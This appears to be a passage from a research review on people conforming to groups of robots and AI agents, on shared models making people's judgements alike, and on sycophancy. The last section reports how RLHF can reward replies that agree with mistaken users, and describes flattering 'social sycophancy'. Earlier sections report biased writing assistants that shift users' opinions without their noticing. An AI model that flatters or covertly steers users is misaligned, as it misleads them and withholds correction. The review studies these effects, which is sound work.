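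Salomons and colleagues give two reasons for the earlier failures. People who can see which line is right do not need a robot's opinion, and they may not trust a robot's judgement. In the picture game, nobody could be sure of the answer. One of the six rounds had a fairly obvious answer, a picture of a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and nobody switched answers in that round.

Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because Shiomi and Hagita's lines were also hard to tell apart, as were some of Beckner and colleagues'. People probably also need a reason to think the robots know better. Participants in the game had one, because the robots had usually agreed with them in the four rounds before first opposing them. Most participants who saw the robots' choices later said they had switched because the robots seemed intelligent or because a majority is usually right. None gave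 peer pressure as the reason, although they rated the pressure higher than the control group did. Their conformity therefore looks mainly informational.

Whether participants followed the robots also depended on how doing so had turned out before. After each round, another robot announced the correct answer. Participants who had followed the robots and been right followed them again 55 per cent of the time the next time the robots disagreed with them, compared with 29 per cent for those who had been wrong. More than half of those who had been misled never followed the robots again. The researchers had arranged for the robots to be right in three of the six rounds and the participant in the other three, so switching to the robots' answer did people no harm on average.

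These studies were all small, with 15 to 20 members in each group of adults with robots. Those that found no effect could easily have missed a modest one, and the percentages for repeated switching are based on a few people's choices. The tasks and robots also differed too much to isolate a single cause.

### One, three or five LLM agents

The robots in these experiments gave answers without reasons. LLM agents can argue for their answers, and five agents would normally offer more arguments than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of more agents from the effect of more arguments by keeping the arguments the same and varying how many agents presented them.

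Each of the 94 online participants discussed two questions: whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads, and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. They talked with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The agents took their side on one topic and opposed them on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, and either one agent presented them all or several took turns. OpenAI's GPT-4 added short replies to what the participant had written.

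Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while people who faced one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it (p < 0.05). Individual shifts varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.02 and 0.80 points respectively. When the topic was video games, the three-agent group moved significantly further towards the agents than the one-agent group did, but the groups hardly differed on self-driving cars (p = 0.92).

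The participants also described the discussions in their own words, and the researchers counted the answers. The last row of the table shows how much closer to or further from the middle of the scale people's opinions moved.

| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Reported some change of opinion after disagreement | 18% | 29% | 37% |
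| Found the opposing arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 37% |
| Became more extreme after agreement, in points | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Ratings of normative influence, such as whether participants had felt they had to agree, rose in a similar way. On a seven-point scale, the five-agent group averaged 3.83 for self-driving cars and 3.72 for video games, compared with 3.13 and 2.92 in the one-agent group. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents also produced significantly more normative influence than one (3.85 against 2.94). All of these averages are below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant felt only mild pressure.

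Some participants felt the pressure more strongly. One compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Two people in the three-agent group said they felt like outsiders when the discussion highlighted the agents' agreement. Part of the pressure may therefore have come from announcing a consensus, which a designer could leave out.

Ratings of informational influence, such as whether people felt persuaded, did not differ significantly between the groups (p from 0.15 to 0.90). Song and colleagues conclude that a group of agents creates normative pressure without making its opinion seem more accurate. This is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. The questions also asked whether the agents had influenced or persuaded people, not whether people had treated the agents' agreement as evidence.

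### The apparent backlash against five agents

Five opposing agents did not move opinions significantly more than one did, even though people felt more pressure from them. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems threatened. On this account, three agents could persuade people without seeming coercive.

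The evidence for a backlash is weak. The researchers did not measure reactance, and they report no significant difference between three and five opposing agents, so the apparent decline may be due to chance. Participants also reported a changed opinion most often in the five-agent group, which counts against a backlash.

When the agents agreed with the participant, five agents made opinions more extreme than three did (p < 0.01). The effect of one agent fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so opinions did not become steadily more extreme as the number of agents rose. For participants who already agree with the agents, moving towards them is the same as becoming more extreme, unless the participant changes sides. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far participants moved towards the agents (p = 0.54), so the result on extremity looks fragile.

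Younger people seemed easier to influence. Among those who faced three opposing agents, movement towards the agents fell by about 0.03 points per year of age, so a 25-year-old would be expected to move about 0.6 points further than a 45-year-old. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), but the relation was significant for the video game topic, where age accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in the three-agent group. Opinion change showed no such trend with one or five agents. Younger people in the five-agent group did report more normative pressure, and this difference was significant for self-driving cars.

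The researchers tested many combinations of topic, group and personal characteristic, so some of these results could be due to chance. Participants in the five-agent group were also younger, averaging 32 years old compared with about 39 in the other two groups. If younger people feel more pressure, age may explain some of the extra pressure in that group, rather than the additional agents.

### Bots on factual and political questions

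Song and colleagues' topics were matters of opinion, on which a majority is less useful as evidence than on matters of fact. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), published in *Societies*, compared the two kinds of question. The researchers ran the experiment with 72 students at Heidelberg University in the summer of 2022. The students first answered 23 general-knowledge questions and rated six statements about economic policy. Later they answered the same items again after seeing three bots' answers. The bots were simple programs without a language model. They had nicknames and AI-generated faces, but the instructions clearly stated that they were bots.

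On 20 of the 23 factual questions, the bots gave the same prepared answer. On policy questions, the computer based their answer on what the student had said earlier. For some students, the bots answered two steps closer to the opposite view on a five-point scale, and for others they gave a more extreme version of the student's own view.

The researchers measured conformity on factual questions as

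(switches to the bots' answer / opportunities to switch to it) − (switches away from it / opportunities to switch away).

For example, a student might at first disagree with the bots on 12 questions and agree on 8. Switching to the bots' answer on 9 of the 12 and away from it on 1 of the 8 would give a score of 0.75 − 0.125, or about 63 per cent, close to the actual average of 63.4 per cent. Random changes of mind cannot explain such a high figure. With five options per question, a student who guessed afresh every time would choose the bots' answer 20 per cent of the time and another answer 80 per cent of the time, for a score of minus 60 per cent.

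On policy statements, the researchers measured how far students moved towards the bots' position, also called the weight of advice. Students moved 22.9 per cent of the way on average, with no significant difference between bots that opposed them and bots that took their view further. People who answer a question twice often drift towards the middle of the scale. The similar results help to rule out this drift as the explanation, because it would have moved students towards the opposing bots but away from the more extreme ones.

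The gap between 63 and 23 per cent fits the idea that people use a majority as evidence when a question has a right answer, although the two formulas measure different things. Students who initially got fewer factual questions right conformed more, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about history and geography conformed less. The bots had no special knowledge of policy, and the researchers attribute the shift in students' answers on policy mainly to normative influence. They add that students may have treated a unanimous answer as a sign of expertise even there.

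Some features of the design probably raised the rate of conformity on factual questions. Students had 20 seconds per question when they answered alone but only 10 when they saw the bots' answers, so copying saved time. They also earned money mainly for accuracy in the round with the bots. The published results do not separate the questions the bots got right from those they got wrong, so we cannot tell whether conforming made the students' answers better or worse. The sample was also narrow, since most participants were social-science students and 85 per cent leaned left.

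Disclosure seems to have had little effect on how students thought of the bots. When the researchers later asked them to describe the others in their group, 90 per cent did not call them bots, and some attributed personalities or political positions to them. The researchers could not tell whether these students had forgotten the instructions, never taken them in or were playing along. But a label at the start of a conversation may not keep users aware that the apparent crowd is artificial, especially if its members have faces and names.

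### Why copies are weak evidence

Following a majority can be sensible because different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that five sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The majority is therefore right 84 per cent of the time, more often than any of its members. If the five sources are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than one copy alone.

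The difference is larger when the group is unanimous, as it was in most of these experiments. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, each independent source that answers yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five of them raise the odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent. Five copies count as one source and give a probability of 70 per cent.

Whether the agents are independent can decide whether a user should give in, even though the screen looks the same either way. Suppose the bookkeeper with the loan contract is 90 per cent sure that the interest is 205 euros, and the only other possible answer is 200, which all four agents give. If the agents are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that 200 is right rises to about 77 per cent, and the bookkeeper should accept it. If they are copies of one another,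 that probability is only about 21 per cent, and the bookkeeper should keep 205.

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. Two agents that run on the same model can give different answers because models generate text partly by chance. Their agreement shows that the model's answer is stable, which makes a random slip less likely but does not rule out an error built into the model. Giving the agents different names, faces or job titles does not make their errors independent.

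Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's answers. In Soffer and colleagues' baseline test, models saw seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question before answering it themselves, and some conformed. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents in open-ended debates tended to adopt the majority's view. It then considers an agent that consults a group of mistaken agents before deciding on a user's behalf. The user would see only one answer and might not know that a majority had shaped it.

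In Song and colleagues' experiment, every participant received the same arguments, so the larger groups of agents offered no additional evidence. Any extra influence three agents had compared with one came from how the arguments were divided among speakers. Participants could not easily have known this, so some may have made a reasonable inference from a misleading display.

### Whether people discount agents that share a source

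People who know that several agents are copies should treat their agreement as a single opinion. Song and colleagues suspect that their participants did something similar. They propose that people see AI agents as products of one system, and so take agreement among them as repetition, whereas they would take agreement among humans as independent confirmation. This would explain why more agents created more pressure without seeming more persuasive. The experiment did not test this explanation, because nobody asked participants whether they thought the agents shared a source.

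*Social Conformity to Bots* suggests the opposite, that people may take agreement among machines as a sign of a reliable rule, a dataset or pooled expertise. If so, knowing that the agents have a common source could make them more convincing. The high rate of conformity on factual questions fits this idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the students were unsure and short of time. The instructions described the bots as about as capable as average people, so students who took that literally had some reason to treat three matching answers as three opinions.

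In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual and value questions with three LLM agents, and found that agreement among the agents had its clearest effects on factual questions. The most relevant evidence comes from participants' own explanations, which showed that some judged the agents partly by whether they seemed to be speaking independently or as a coalition. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination, and some held more firmly to their original view.

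When people discount agents' agreement because it seems coordinated, they are relying on how the agents sound. Fluent copies of one agent could pass as independent if their styles varied, while independent agents that happened to use similar phrases could seem coordinated. Holding a view more firmly because the opposition seems orchestrated can also be anticonformity. Suspicion of the agents is a reason to give their agreement less weight, but it does not make the opposite answer more likely to be true.

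None of these experiments compared people who knew that the agents shared a model with people who believed that the agents were independent. Researchers could make this comparison using identical answers and a short, truthful label, then check whether users gave five copies of a model about the same weight as one. Lee and Lee propose similar interface cues to show whether agents share tools, memory or sources. These cues would give users the information they need, but it is not yet clear whether users would apply it correctly.

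### Private belief and lasting change

Most of the robot and bot experiments recorded people's answers while they were exposed to the majority's view. In Vollmer and colleagues' study, the children answered aloud while the robots were at the table. Salomons and colleagues' participants knew that the other players would see their final answers, and the students in Heidelberg could see the bots' answers as they chose their own. People who changed their answers in these settings may have been complying with the majority, may have changed their beliefs or, in the students' case, may have been guessing quickly. None of these researchers repeated the questions in private after the majority had gone.

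Song and colleagues came closer to measuring private opinion, because participants completed the final survey after the conversations ended, when they had nothing to gain from agreeing with the agents. The shift towards the position of three opposing agents is therefore some evidence that private views changed. However, participants may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The whole session also lasted about 45 minutes, and a shift of half a point on a six-point scale could disappear by the next day.

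The effect could also grow over time, because Moscovici expected conversion to be delayed. A survey taken straight after a discussion might miss people who change their minds later, once they have thought the arguments through. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to survey the same people again some weeks later, without the agents present, and compare them with people who had read the same arguments from a single source.

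Repeated contact might also change how strongly a group of agents influences users. Participants in Salomons and colleagues' study soon stopped following robots that had misled them, but they learned the correct answer after every round. Users who discuss self-driving cars or economic policy with a group of agents get no such feedback, so they may never find out that the agents misled them.

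## How shared models make many people's judgements alike

People's judgements can also become more alike without pressure from a group. Many people ask a few models similar questions, and those models tend to give similar answers. If each user accepts part of what a model suggests, users' views converge, even though no user knows what the others asked.

### Careful users and a less varied population

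How independently people judge is a separate matter from how much their views vary. The students who judged Asch's lines alone had no influence on one another, yet nearly all gave the same answers because the right line was obvious. If everyone copied a different adviser without thinking, their answers would vary widely even though nobody had exercised judgement.

Convergence can even come from people who weigh an AI's advice perfectly. Take again the user who cuts a typical error of 20 to about 9 by moving 80 per cent of the way to the estimate of an AI with a typical error of 10. Now suppose that 100 such users, whose own errors are independent of one another, get the same estimate from the same AI. Each of them gains, but the average of their estimates gets worse. Without the AI, their errors largely cancel out, and the average is typically off by only 20/√100 = 2. With the AI, every final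 estimate contains 80 per cent of the same mistake, which averaging cannot remove. The typical error of the average is then

√(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²/100) ≈ 8.

This loss matters only if someone pools the estimates, as a forecaster or committee might. A hundred people who each want to know what their own house is worth are better off asking the AI.

### Stories and ideas

Researchers first noticed this conflict between individual and collective results in creative work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted creativity, traces the observation to several experiments from 2024. In one of them, Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted stories received higher creativity ratings than stories by unaided writers but were more alike. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case from a reanalysis of another experiment, in which people designed toys. Only 6 per cent of the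 ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the human ones.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined how the loss grows as more people use the same AI. Their participants either wrote very short stories or suggested hypotheses, for instance about why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. The researchers collected about 50 answers to each task for each way of dividing the work between person and AI. They defined diversity as the average dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random. If a share x of the population uses the AI, diversity is

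(1 − x)²H + 2x(1 − x)M + x²A,

where H is the average dissimilarity between two answers from people working alone, A is the average between two AI-assisted answers, and M is the average between one answer of each kind.

Suppose the average difference between two people's answers is 0.8 when neither uses the AI, 0.9 when only one does and 0.2 when both do. When one person in ten uses the AI, diversity, measured as the average difference across all pairs, rises slightly from 0.80 to 0.81 because the AI-assisted answers differ from everyone else's. It falls to 0.70 when half the population uses the AI and to 0.20 when everyone does. A study done while the tool has few users could therefore find that it adds variety and miss the later decline.

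Light use of AI by many people can affect the diversity of answers as much as heavy use by a few. In a simplified version of the model, Nguyen and colleagues treat each assisted answer as coming from either the person or the AI, and define the AI's influence as the probability that the answer comes from the AI. The effect on diversity then depends on the share of people who use the AI multiplied by its influence. If 80 per cent of people use an AI that determines a quarter of their answers, diversity changes as much as if 20 per cent copied every answer from it.

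In the main experiments, which used a single model, answers generally became better and less varied as people used the AI more, and diversity fell fastest when people simply copied its answers. The researchers simulated different levels of use by mixing answers from people with and without the AI. In a further study on hypotheses, they let participants choose whether to accept the AI's help. The last three columns of the table compare each group, including those who declined help, with people who had no AI, whose score is 1.00.

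| Help on offer | Accepted it | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Each row is based on only 50 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the kind of help that reduced diversity the most also improved quality the most and saved the most time, so people who care only about their own answer have little reason to avoid it. *AI and jobs* calls this a social dilemma.

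The evidence is less clear on which part of the work people should keep for themselves. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. The metaphors became less varied when an AI supplied ideas, but stayed varied when it refined people's own ideas. Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their study, diversity held up best when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answer. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because a metaphor consists of little more than its idea, while a hypothesis or a story leaves the writer more to add.

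The metaphor experiment also found that non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers when they wrote without AI. When participants had AI-generated ideas, this difference was no longer detectable. People with unusual backgrounds may therefore lose the most by using a shared source of ideas, or at least the population may lose the most when they do.

### Opinions that arrive as suggestions

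Writing assistants can also change people's opinions on the subject they are writing about. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed this in 2023 with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant feels to users like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

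Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

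Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift, Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers had expected either step to protect people. One possible reason it didn't is that people feel bound by a position once they have written it down, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did. A warning about the source may do little if the user now regards the sentence as their own.

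People also seem to edit AI text very little, even when it is supposed to express their political views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each statement. An AI then wrote its own version from one of these three inputs, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. The rate stayed below 30 per cent for every kind of input, even when the AI had only the rating and had to supply all the reasons. Some participants may have thought the paragraph expressed their view well, and others may have wanted to finish quickly. Either way, readers would see the AI's reasons under many different people's names.

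Feeling in control is an unreliable sign of independence when people write with an AI assistant. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), users of an opinionated assistant said they remained in charge of their writing, even when they accepted its suggestions. One user who disagreed with the assistant accepted a few suggestions anyway while thinking about how to delete them.

A shared assistant makes people's opinions more alike only if it leans the same way with different users. If it took each user's side, people would remain as divided as before. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested how far models follow the user's preference. When asked to argue for one side, every model did so, whatever its default position. When a user instead asked for advice on a real decision, the models responded less to the user's stated preference, while their own positions influenced the answer as much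 as before. This lean was not due to a lack of ability, since all the models could argue either side on request.

### Advice that favours existing policy

One such lean, towards the status quo, appears across many models. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović describe it in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

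The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent. They presented each version to six chatbots, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70 per cent of the existing plans and 34 per cent of the new ones. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation in the answers, so switching to another chatbot would not usually avoid the bias.

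The trade-off in each pair of questions was the same, so a difference this large means that the chatbots' advice depended heavily on what people had already decided. Some preference for existing policy can be sensible, since change has drawbacks and a policy may have survived because it works. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, and they did not test whether people follow the chatbots' advice.

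A chatbot bias against change could weaken support for change within countries while leaving the differences between them in place. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) notes that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where the cars are common, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

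### Groups in which people and agents talk

The users in these studies worked separately. When people and AI agents talk repeatedly, the similarity between the agents can also shape the whole group's language. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with groups of 24 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired, and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Higher scores earned them more money. The human members knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

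Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between members' descriptions in the last round. It did not rise or fall steadily with the share of agents:

| Share of agents | Humans in the group | Consensus compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | (0.695) |
| 12.5% | 21 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 | about 4% higher |

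The group settled on human-style descriptions when it had few AI agents, and on agent-style descriptions when 75 per cent of its members were agents. At proportions in between, the humans and agents did not settle on a shared style. The mostly human group described the shape as a sitting rabbit, while the group dominated by agents listed triangles and squares. Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the shape to something in the real world. The average fell from 0.80 in the group with 12.5 per cent agents to 0.05 in the group with 75 per cent.

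The agents influenced people because they all ran on the same model, which made their descriptions much more alike than people's before any interaction, and because they adopted less of their partners' wording than people did in the first 20 rounds. Each adjustment people made was small and sensible, since a closer match paid better, but together these adjustments drew people towards the agents' language. With a weaker model that could not keep its wording consistent, consensus in a group with one third agents was much stronger, at 0.725 instead of 0.534.

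Agents affected the vocabulary even when they were a minority. Chen and colleagues report that agents, who made up one third of the members, contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. This figure is a score adjusted for group size, and 50 per cent would mean that each agent had as much influence as each human. If a word scored 60.7, each agent used it about one and a half times as often as each human in the rounds when it was first spreading. Agents would then account for about 44 per cent of those early uses, which is more than their share of the group but less than a majority.

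After the game, participants looked back at nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about 0.46 points less willing on a five-point scale when they believed the partner was an AI, and more willing when the wording was close to the group's average. In the group with 75 per cent agents, the first effect reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that conformity pressure gradually overcame people's resistance. However, the reversal comes from comparing different groups, and the group with 75 per cent agents included only six people.

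Those six people also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with few agents did, which resembles compliance. But the game had no right answer and paid people to match, so going along with the agents was not bad judgement. The initial resistance was not necessarily good judgement, because it depended on both what a description said and who appeared to have written it.

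Judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers ran only one group for each share of agents. A group's language can depend on a phrase that happens to catch on early, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the particular group rather than its share of agents. The low consensus at one third is better supported, because two more groups with the same model and modified instructions did no better. The recovery at 75 per cent is partly due to the large number of pairs made up of two agents. In a group of 18 agents and 6 people, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and only 15 consist of two people. A high average therefore mostly shows that the agents agreed with one another.

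### Why Go players became more inventive

The board game Go seems to contradict all this. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program of similar design became available in 2017. *Computers and chess masters* summarises what followed. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human players' moves, which had been fairly stable, rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. In a related study, Korean players doing military service without access to the program did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that players also became more inventive, and that novel play was associated with better decisions.

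However, new moves do not necessarily make play more diverse, because thousands of players may be making the same new move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo's successor would have chosen the same moves. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, so human players seem to have left their old traditions and converged on the machine's way of playing.

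They still improved, unlike people who copied a faulty chatbot. One difference is that players could learn something new from the Go program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the best-known example, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo's successor learned by playing against itself, with little or no reliance on human games, whereas writing assistants learn largely from what people have already written.

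Go also tests what a player has learned. Players use the programs to study and to review their games, as *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes, but have to play without them. Someone who copies an opening without understanding it may lose because they don't know how to answer an unexpected reply. Someone who writes an essay on the death penalty gets no comparable result to show that an argument was weak. The Korean comparison supports the view that access to the program caused the improvement, but none of these studies shows which feature of Go made the difference.

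### Showing people several answers

Some researchers blame the usual chatbot design, in which a single voice presents one finished answer, for making users' judgements alike. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose interfaces that show several personas with different perspectives side by side. They expect this to make users compare answers and to preserve a wider range of views. Their paper reviews other work and does not test such an interface experimentally.

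Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked 247 people to write two short essays. Some wrote alone, some had either ChatGPT or Claude as an assistant, and some had both in different roles. In argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The ideas of people who wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.735. Similarity was higher with one assistant, at 0.748 (p = 0.033), but with two it was almost the same as without AI, at 0.737. Essays improved about as much with two assistants as with one, though people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

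These results are promising but weak. The differences in similarity are tiny, and the direct comparison between one assistant and two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). The pair also combined two models and gave them specialised roles, so the experiment cannot show whether several personas of one model, the cheaper option that Ghosh and colleagues have in mind, would work as well.

Giving different users different sources can also create variety. Nguyen and colleagues did this with an AI that drew its answers from five models and many personas, and it preserved more diversity than a single model in most of their comparisons. But each user could still copy the answer they received, so answers would vary more across the population without any individual necessarily thinking harder. Showing each user several answers at least gives them something to compare.

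It is less clear whether people judge better as a result. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people practised mathematics problems with a tutor, with two AI "peers" who made typical mistakes, with all three, or with no help. On a later test without AI, those who had practised with all three got about 65 per cent right, and those who had only the tutor got 59 per cent. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

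Several answers also help less if they share errors, which is likely when they come from personas of one model and possible even when they come from separate models. If a user had asked all six chatbots in Wynes and colleagues' study about a policy, most of the answers would probably have been more favourable if the policy was already in force.

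## How agreeable assistants weaken self-criticism, and how developers try to change them

An AI system can also adopt its user's view. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. Suppose the bookkeeper with the loan contract overlooks the clause on compounding, calculates the interest as 200 euros and asks an assistant to confirm the figure. If the assistant agrees, the bookkeeper has not given in to anyone, and an experiment that counted changed answers would find no conformity. But a different answer from the assistant was the most likely thing to make the bookkeeper reread the contract, and the bookkeeper did not get one.

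An assistant that gives way does not make its user independent, because repeating the user's opinion gives them nothing new to weigh. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the user scored 60 alone and could reach 92 with the AI, because only the AI was right on 32 questions. If the AI sees the user's answers first and gives way in half of their disagreements, it offers only 16 of those corrections, and the best possible score falls to 76. If it always gives way, the user still scores 60.

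An agreeable assistant may leave users worse off than having no AI, because they can mistake its agreement for evidence. For example, someone might be 70 per cent sure of a false claim and believe that an assistant endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. The assistant's agreement would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, a probability of about 90 per cent. Three agreeing replies, treated as separate evidence, would raise it above 99 per cent. If the assistant in fact endorses 95 per cent of claims whether they are true or false, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 70 per cent. The person's arithmetic is correct but relies on a mistaken belief about the assistant, which thinking harder about the claim would not necessarily reveal.

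### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy often increases during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers adjust a model to people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can happen even if people like agreement only slightly more than correction.

First, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every reply a score r that predicts these choices:

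P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two replies with equal scores should each win half of the comparisons. If one scores 0.2 higher, it should win about 55 per cent, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88 per cent. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores, while limiting how far it departs from its original behaviour.

Suppose that, on a set of questions where the user is wrong, raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 55 per cent of the time, and that the assistant agrees with 20 per cent of these users before this training. The reward model learns to score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training with strength β then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.2β). With a larger β, the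 developer lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour to get high scores.

| Strength of training (β) | Mistaken users the assistant agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Raters in this example preferred agreement by only 55 to 45, but strong training produces an assistant that agrees with almost everyone. This happens because training maximizes the score rather than reproducing the raters' split, and agreeing replies score slightly higher.

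The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If raters chose the agreeing reply only 45 per cent of the time, training with a strength of 10 would reduce agreement from 20 to about 3 per cent. The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. If raters instead favoured agreement, an assistant that began by agreeing with 1 per cent of mistaken users, because it knew the answer well, would reach only 7 per cent at that strength, compared with 65 per cent for one that began at 20.

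Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models more often favour replies that agree with a mistaken user or replies that correct the error. They adapted factual questions so that the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or mistakenly challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

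The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply became more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, although the reward models were public and commercial assistants go through many other kinds of training.

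On most of the prompts, the reward models favoured the correction, so human feedback does not always push a model towards agreement. Whether it does depends on the question and how the user phrases it. The reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when users challenged the model's answer, which suggests that pressing an assistant can raise the reward for agreeing, even when the user has offered no new argument.

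The reason raters like agreement is less certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to choose replies that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find an agreeing reply kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's mistake, so a reply that repeats it looks correct to them.

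Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are an important cause, the problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They did not test this. It would apply directly to a chatbot's thumbs-up button, because a user who believes something false is likely to use the button to reward a reply that repeats it.

### How often models take the user's side

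Researchers can detect agreement on a factual question fairly easily because they know the right answer. Agreement is harder to recognise when people ask for advice about their own behaviour. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy, a general affirmation of users' actions, views and self-image.

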